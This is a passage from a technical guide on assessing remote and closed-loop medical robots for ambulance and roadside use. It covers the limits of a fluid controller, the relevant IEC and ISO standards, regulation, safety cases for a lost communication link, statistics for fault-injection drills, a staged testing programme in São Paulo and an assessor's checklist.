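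**The response should match the dose.** A steady blood pressure proves little by itself. A patient at 62 mmHg whose norepinephrine has risen from 0.03 to 0.10 µg/kg/min is getting worse, because the drug is masking a lack of blood. A patient is also getting worse if 560 mL raised the pressure by 8 mmHg in one cycle and the same volume raised it by only 2 mmHg in the next. Heart rate is a poor substitute for this comparison. ReFit's pigs were in severe shock before treatment, yet their heart rates averaged 102 beats a minute in the laboratory group and 87 in the travelling group, both below the threshold of 110.

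The supervisor may also need to overrule the choice of fluid. The fourth travelling pig did well for 45 minutes after its first transfusion, so under its rules the system would treat any later fall in blood pressure with salt solution. A patient who starts bleeding again at that point needs more blood, if any is available.

Some patients fail to respond because the controller cannot treat the cause. The ventilator that ReFit depends on can turn a small air leak from a lung into a tension pneumothorax. Blood pressure then falls and the pulse quickens, as in bleeding, so the controller gives fluid and norepinephrine when the patient needs a needle in the chest to release the trapped air. The controller does not measure the other signs: one side of the chest barely moves, the ventilator needs more pressure to inflate the lungs, or the neck veins swell.

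**The remaining fluid** limits how long the treatment can run. At the highest dose, a 70 kg patient uses 700 mL a cycle, so two litres run out in the third cycle, less than 45 minutes after the start. ReFit's transported pigs had used about 24 mL/kg by two hours, which would be 1.7 litres for that patient, but the amounts varied so much that an ambulance should carry at least twice that. An empty norepinephrine syringe is even more urgent than running out of fluid.

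A remote specialist can do only part of this. In the last two flights, the Pittsburgh team changed the rate of an anaesthetic pump from the laboratory, but nobody can change a bag, feel for a pulse or release trapped air remotely. If the patient is travelling alone, the service should start the treatment only if the fluid will outlast the journey by a margin.

The limits in this table are suggestions for a service's doctors to test.

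| What to check | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signal believable? | No new reading for 10 seconds; monitor and controller differ; arm cuff differs by more than 10 mmHg; irregular pulse or the patient's own breaths | Feel for a pulse; check the cable and the sensor's height; hold the drug rate and choose fluid by hand until the readings agree |
| Does the response match the dose? | Three increases in a row; the same dose raises the pressure by less than half as much as before | Look for new bleeding and press on it; give blood if there is any; do not simply raise the limits |
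| Is the cause outside what the controller can treat? | Pressure stays low with a variation below 10%; uneven chest movement; rising ventilator pressure; swollen neck veins | Pause further fluid and keep the drug running; examine the chest and heart; relieve trapped air |
| How much is left? | Fluid or drug will run out before arrival at the present rate | Prepare the next bag or syringe before the pump is empty; arrange to meet another crew; ask the specialist whether a lower target pressure is safe |

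## Testing the system and judging it against the standards

Once a service has set its delay limits, fallback states and handover drills, it has to convince a regulator, an ethics committee or its own medical director that they work. Any of these assessors is likely to start from the published standards. Those standards were not written for a treatment robot at a roadside, so the assessor has to combine several and then look for what they leave out.

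### Which standard answers which question

Most of the relevant standards belong to or support an IEC series called *Medical electrical equipment*. Its general standard, IEC 60601-1, covers the basic safety of electrical devices used on patients, and the other parts add to it.

| Standard and edition | Question it answers | What bears on delay, handover or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | What could cause harm, and has the manufacturer reduced the risk enough? | A lost link, a late command and a failed handover all belong in the risk analysis |
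| IEC 60601-1-12 (2014, amended 2020) | Can the equipment cope with an ambulance or a roadside? | Interrupted power, batteries, shock, water, electromagnetic interference |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Does a surgical robot move and stop safely? | Stopping; loss of information that the surgeon needs |
| IEC 60601-1-10 (2007, amended 2013 and 2020) | Did the manufacturer develop a closed-loop controller soundly? | Displays, logs, disturbances, differences between patients |
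| IEC 60601-1-8 (2006, amended 2012 and 2020) | Will people notice an alarm and know how urgent it is? | Priority depends on how soon harm would follow |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) | Can the intended users work it without dangerous mistakes? | Tests of takeover with real users |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Did the manufacturer develop and maintain the software carefully enough? | Timeouts, reconnection, updates |
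| IEC 80001-1 (2021) | Who manages the risks when a device joins a network? | Responsibility for the link |

National regulators sometimes expect an older edition of a standard than the newest one. In part 2-77 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), the committees recommend that countries wait at least three years before adopting a new text. For the latest amendment on surgical robots, that period ended only in November 2026.

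ISO 14971 provides the method that the other standards build on. The manufacturer lists what could harm someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks and keeps checking them once the product is in use. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. For a pressure pad, the manufacturer would put a spring behind it before adding an alarm for lost pressure, and would not rely on a warning in the manual. But the manufacturer also decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow ISO 14971 correctly and choose very different limits for a lost link.

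Part 1-12 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) is the only one of the eight that deals specifically with pre-hospital care. It has separate mechanical tests for devices fixed in a road ambulance, carried to the scene or flown. It applies only if the manufacturer's instructions name this kind of use, so a service that installs a hospital robot in an ambulance may be using a machine that nobody has assessed for that use. The contents list has no heading for communication links, so a robot could pass every test and still lose contact when the ambulance goes under a bridge. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) gives a stability date of 2028, so this gap may remain for some time.

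### Robots that cut and controllers that dose

Chinzei (2019), who led the group that wrote the surgical robot standard, explains it from a late draft in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*. The standard's two central requirements are that the risk must stay acceptable if the information needed for surgery gets worse, and if the robot's control of its instrument gets worse. The first would cover a frozen picture, and the second a drifting position estimate. A tele-operated robot must also stop quickly when the operator asks. Annexes cover the different ways of stopping and how to calculate stopping performance.

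A quick stop may be enough for a needle outside the chest, but not for a pad that is holding back a bleed.

Chinzei notes that a surgeon looking at the inside of the patient cannot also watch the robot's arms, so an assistant or nurse may watch them and react to danger. A clinician at the roadside could have the same role.

The standard covers only robots that hold invasive instruments. This includes a robot that holds a chest needle or a clamp inside the body, but apparently not one that holds an ultrasound probe on the skin or presses a pad on the groin. Chinzei, for example, excludes a bone-setting robot attached to the skin but includes one attached with screws. The manufacturer of a robot that presses a pad on the groin should apply the standard anyway, because the patient can die if the pad slips.

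The standard also had no requirements specific to autonomy, because Chinzei's group wanted more experience before making any mandatory. Regulators objected to the word "robot" because they felt it implied that the machine performed the operation. The committee settled on "robotically assisted surgical equipment", on the understanding that a surgeon keeps some control or supervision. A MASH robot that chooses its own treatment would not fit that assumption. The draft revision, part 2-77 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), still covers robots that assist surgery, and an assessor should check the final text for rules on autonomy.

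The main standard for automatic infusion is part 1-10 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). It covers controllers that adjust something measured in the patient, such as blood pressure, so it clearly covers ReFit. It probably does not cover a motor that holds a pad at 60 newtons, because the motor controls the force on the pad rather than something measured in the patient. IEC excludes a ventilator that regulates the pressure in its own breathing system for much the same reason.

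The final draft of the 2020 amendment, also titled *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2020), requires the equipment to display and be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measurement it is controlling, and any other patient measurement it uses. For ReFit these would include the target pressure, the doses, the actual pressure and the pulse pressure variation. A log like this would have helped the Pittsburgh team reconstruct the loose-cable failure, but shortening the failure would have required an alarm.

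The amendment also requires manufacturers to describe how patients differ and how each patient changes over time. For resuscitation, they should therefore show what the controller does when a patient stops responding to fluid, a situation in which the Army's controller had problems. IEC warns that ordinary software validation may not be enough to show this. A working group has drafted a second edition, which is still under development as part of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*.

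### Alarms, users, software and networks

IEC 60601-1-8 ranks alarms by how severe the harm would be and how soon it would follow. A slipped pad should therefore have the highest priority, while a clamp that can safely be left for another hour should have a lower one. Engineers need to know the tolerance times before they can set the alarms properly.

IEC 62366-1 requires the manufacturer to identify user mistakes that could cause harm and to test the finished controls with people like the intended users. For an ambulance robot, the test users should be practising paramedics wearing gloves.

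IEC 62304 sets stricter requirements for software that could cause greater harm. The code for timeouts and reconnection would normally fall into the strictest class, since an error in either could kill. Part 1-10 no longer cites IEC 62304, but only because the general standard now contains the software steps it needs.

IEC 80001-1 is for hospitals and other organizations that connect medical devices to a network. It gives them a process for agreeing with manufacturers and suppliers on who is responsible for each risk.

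### What falls between the standards

The largest gap in the standards concerns public networks that work as part of the device. The general standard requires a manufacturer to state what kind of network the device needs and what could happen if the network doesn't meet those needs. IEC 80001-1 helps a hospital manage a network that it runs or buys. Neither standard can make a phone company keep the delay below 250 ms on a particular road, or stop it from changing its masts overnight. The service should treat the network as a component that will fail, monitor it continuously and repeat the route tests regularly. It can also pay for priority on the network, but that does not help where there is no signal.

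Four other questions have no answer in any of the eight standards:

- How long may the total delay be for each task?
- Must a rescue take less time than the patient can tolerate in the fallback state?
- How should a robot hand over to someone who cannot perform the procedure?
- What must a remote specialist be able to see before approving a step?

The technical report on autonomy, IEC TR 60601-4-1, is only guidance, and the professional guidelines for telesurgery assume that a surgeon is near the patient. A service therefore has to write and explain its own requirements.

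### What regulators allowed in late 2026

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices advises manufacturers on how to design and test controllers like ReFit, with attention to faulty sensors, fallback modes and users who misunderstand what the controller is doing. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers that follow it still need the agency's permission to sell a device.

On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a 66-year-old man in Minneola, Florida, from a console 35 miles away in Celebration. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes this remote operation as the first of its kind between two US hospitals. It was part of an FDA-authorized study in which surgeons had already performed nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, more than 7,000 miles apart.

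A qualified surgeon was in the room in Minneola, so the study sets no precedent for using a robot without one. Patel said important questions about safety, effectiveness and technical performance remain under investigation.

Roadside trials are also difficult because many of the patients cannot consent. US rules allow emergency research without prior consent only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient stands to benefit directly, and the researchers consult the community beforehand. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar exception, under which researchers seek consent as soon as they can.

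The same regulation puts closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment in class III, its highest risk class, along with automatic defibrillators. An independent body must assess class III devices before they go on sale. A robot that only moves an ultrasound probe would probably be in a lower class.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI in devices that need an independent assessment. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For a pad pressing on an artery, a safe state has to mean that the pad keeps pressing. The EU has postponed this requirement, which now applies from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

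The Act may not cover some of these robots. It does not apply to systems built exclusively for military use, and ReFit may not count as AI because it follows fixed rules that people wrote. A careful service would provide the same oversight in both cases, since the patient faces the same danger.

### A safety case for a lost link

A robot can meet every applicable standard and still be unsafe for a particular use. A safety case addresses that use directly. It consists of a claim about what is safe and under which conditions, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The FDA already recommends safety cases for infusion pumps.

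The claim "Loss of the link does not injure the patient" is too broad to test because it covers every patient, task and place. A narrower version, with illustrative figures, might be: "If the link fails while the robot is pressing a pad on a groin artery, in this model of ambulance with one paramedic on board, the patient loses less than 200 mL of extra blood, and the leg goes without blood for no more than 60 minutes." The argument for this narrower claim has six steps.

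| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot detects the loss within 200 ms | Interrupted links on the bench | Messages still arrive, but the picture is frozen |
| 2. It keeps the force constant | Force recordings on a phantom that moves and bleeds | The force is right, but the pad has slid off the artery |
| 3. The pressure lasts until someone takes over | Battery, spring and brake tests in a moving ambulance | One fault cuts both the link and the power |
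| 4. The paramedic takes over correctly and in time | Unannounced drills | The paramedic is busy with another patient |
| 5. The patient can tolerate the wait | Doctors' judgement; experience with tourniquets | This patient had already lost more blood than anyone knew |
| 6. Nothing moves when the link returns | Repeated reconnections after the operator has moved the hand control | An old command survives in the software |

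The argument is weakest at step 5. Engineers can test the other steps on the real vehicle, but they cannot experiment on injured people to find a patient's tolerance time. More drills will not help, so the service can only choose a short time with a wide margin, exclude patients who are already close to the limit, and record what happens in the first uses.

Step 3 also assumes that only the link fails. In a collision, the ambulance could lose both its link and its power while the paramedic is injured. The claim assumes one paramedic who is able to act, so the service must either make a separate argument for that case or openly accept the risk.

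The people who built the robot will naturally look for evidence that supports their claim, so somebody else should go through the table and try to prove each step wrong.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a service runs 60 link-loss drills and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

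(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 60 drills the limit is about 5%, so as many as one lost link in 20 could still end badly.

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The shortcut 3/*n* does not work for very small numbers. For two drills it would give 150%, so the table uses the full formula.)

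One failure in 60 drills raises the limit to about 8%. A team that repairs the fault may start a new count, but it should report the old one too. Otherwise it could keep restarting until it got a clean series by chance.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real use. Sixty runs in one afternoon, with one crew on one road, are much weaker evidence than 60 runs spread over several crews, vehicles and seasons. Repeating the same fault 60 times may show only that the software responds the same way each time.

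Engineers should time test interruptions to hit each step of a procedure, because random timing can miss the most dangerous moment. If a needle takes two seconds to cross the chest wall in a five-minute procedure, a random interruption has a 1 in 150 chance of falling within those two seconds. With sixty random interruptions, the chance that at least one would do so is only 33%.

Testing the steps of a safety case separately gives weaker evidence about the whole chain than testing them together. If five steps each pass all 60 tests, each could still fail 5% of the time, and in the worst case the whole chain could fail about a quarter of the time. If the complete chain passes 60 drills, the 5% figure applies to the chain as a whole. Separate tests are still worth doing because they show which part to repair.

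The injury rate also depends on how often the link fails. If it fails in one treatment in ten and up to 5% of those failures injure the patient, link failures could cause injury in up to 1 in 200 treatments.

### From the bench to the first patient

A record of runs without failures takes so long to build that most testing has to happen where runs are cheap and failures are harmless. At each stage, the team should cause faults on purpose (fault injection). The numbers in the table are suggestions.

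| Stage | What it adds | Faults to inject | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench: robot, phantom and artificial link | Thousands of automatic runs | Cut the link in every step; replay delays and losses from the route logs; freeze the picture; falsify the force reading; cut the power; unplug every cable | 3,000 clean interruptions of each critical step |
| Simulator: specialists and scene clinicians with a manikin | People who can misunderstand | The same faults without warning; two alarms at once; a specialist who stops answering | The slowest handover is shorter than the tolerance time |
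| Animal or cadaver | Real tissue | Cut the link with the needle in the chest or the clamp half closed; let the pad slip; put the pressure sensor at the wrong height | Injury and blood loss stay within limits set beforehand |
| Field exercise with a manikin | Vehicle, weather and public network | Drive through dead spots; switch off one modem; shift the patient on the stretcher | 60 clean link losses over several crews and routes |
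| Supervised first use | Patients | Harmless faults only, such as switching off the backup link while the tool is clear of the patient | Independent reviewers approve each small group of patients |

At one run a minute, 3,000 bench interruptions take 50 hours, so a machine can finish them in a few days, while 60 field drills may take months.

A cadaver has human anatomy, so it suits tests of where a needle goes, while a live pig suits tests of whether a clamp holds. A surgeon should be ready to step in during both kinds of test, as long as the records show how the robot would have done without help.

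When a fault first appears at a late stage, the team should add a test for it to the earlier stages. Unplugging each cable on a bench would probably have revealed ReFit's missing alarm within minutes.

The robot's first task should be moving an ultrasound probe, which does the least harm if it fails. Needles and clamps should come later, where a doctor beside the patient can do the procedure by hand. An infusion controller can start with less risk by only recording its advice, as in the planned CRUISE study. The team should write down in advance which results would make them stop.

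### A staged programme in São Paulo

Terra and colleagues describe how a Brazilian public hospital system introduced lung telesurgery in stages, with the surgeon and patient about 10 km apart. The programme involved planned operations in prepared theatres, but a prehospital service could copy its structure.

The team first had 28 robotic surgeons do three standard tasks on models. Twenty-three used the hospitals' wired network and five used a private 5G link. Success rates ranged from 82.1% to 100% across the tasks, and 27 of the 28 surgeons considered the system suitable for clinical use. All the failures and partial successes happened on the wired network, which had the shorter delay, so delay probably did not cause them. However, the comparison is weak because only five surgeons used 5G and surgeons were assigned to a network according to when they were available.

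At this stage, the team sampled the network only about every five minutes, so it could have missed almost any short freeze. For the operations on patients, it switched to monitoring the network continuously in both directions.

Before the first operation, the team wrote a safety protocol that put technical staff at both ends and experienced thoracic surgeons at the bedside. The local team would take over if the delay went above 200 ms, if there was a technical or surgical problem, or if something went wrong at the local console. The 200 ms limit follows a 2022 resolution by Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, although Terra and colleagues note that the country has no specific regulatory pathway for telesurgery.

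If the monitor measured only network delay, that 200 ms limit may be too high. A robot and video system that adds 120 ms, as the one in the Beijing pig experiments seemed to, would bring the total delay at the limit to 320 ms.

The surgeon then operated on two patients, a number the manufacturer had fixed in advance. In one operation, which took 106 minutes, the surgeon removed a tumour that had spread to the lung of a 21-year-old man. In the other, which took 140 minutes, the surgeon removed part of the upper left lung of a 47-year-old woman with early cancer. Neither patient had complications during surgery, and both went home within two days.

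Terra and colleagues tested the network and the surgeons first, then wrote the protocol, and only then treated patients, which is the right order. But they acknowledge that the rules for switching to local control remain untested, because the highest delay was 12 ms, a small fraction of the limit, and nothing else triggered the protocol. They describe no deliberate interruptions and no animal or cadaver stage. Cutting the link during a few of the model tasks would have tested the switch without endangering anyone.

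The published network figures also need checking. For the first patient, the paper reports both "no packet loss" and a mean loss of 0.1%. A mean jitter of 10 ms is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 11 ms and a maximum of 12 ms. Differences in definition or rounding may explain these discrepancies, but an assessor has good reason to ask for the original logs.

After two operations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78%, so Terra and colleagues are right to present their work as an early test of feasibility.

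### An assessor's checklist

An assessor should get written answers to all of these questions. A missing answer to question 6, 7 or 9 is reason enough to refuse permission.

1. Do the manufacturer's instructions name the roadside, ambulance or battlefield as a place of use?
2. Which edition of each standard did the manufacturer apply, and what did it do where no standard fits?
3. For each task, who decides whether to treat, and who can refuse or stop?
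4. What is the total delay from hand to screen on the real routes, including the worst 1% and 0.1% of cases?
5. Which tests produced the warning and stop levels, and did the specialists who will use the robot take part?
6. What does the robot do in each step if it loses the link, the video, the force sensor, the power or its position estimate?
7. Where does each tolerance time come from, and is the slowest measured rescue shorter?
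8. Has everyone who may have to take over passed an unannounced drill in this type of vehicle?
9. Which faults did the team inject, in which steps and how often, and how many runs failed, including those before a repair?
10. Do the original logs from both ends match the reported results?
11. How will the service notice if the phone or satellite company changes its network?
12. Which tests does the team repeat after a software update?
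13. Under what legal permission will the team treat its first patients, and how will it handle consent?
14. Who outside the team can stop the programme, and which results would oblige them to?
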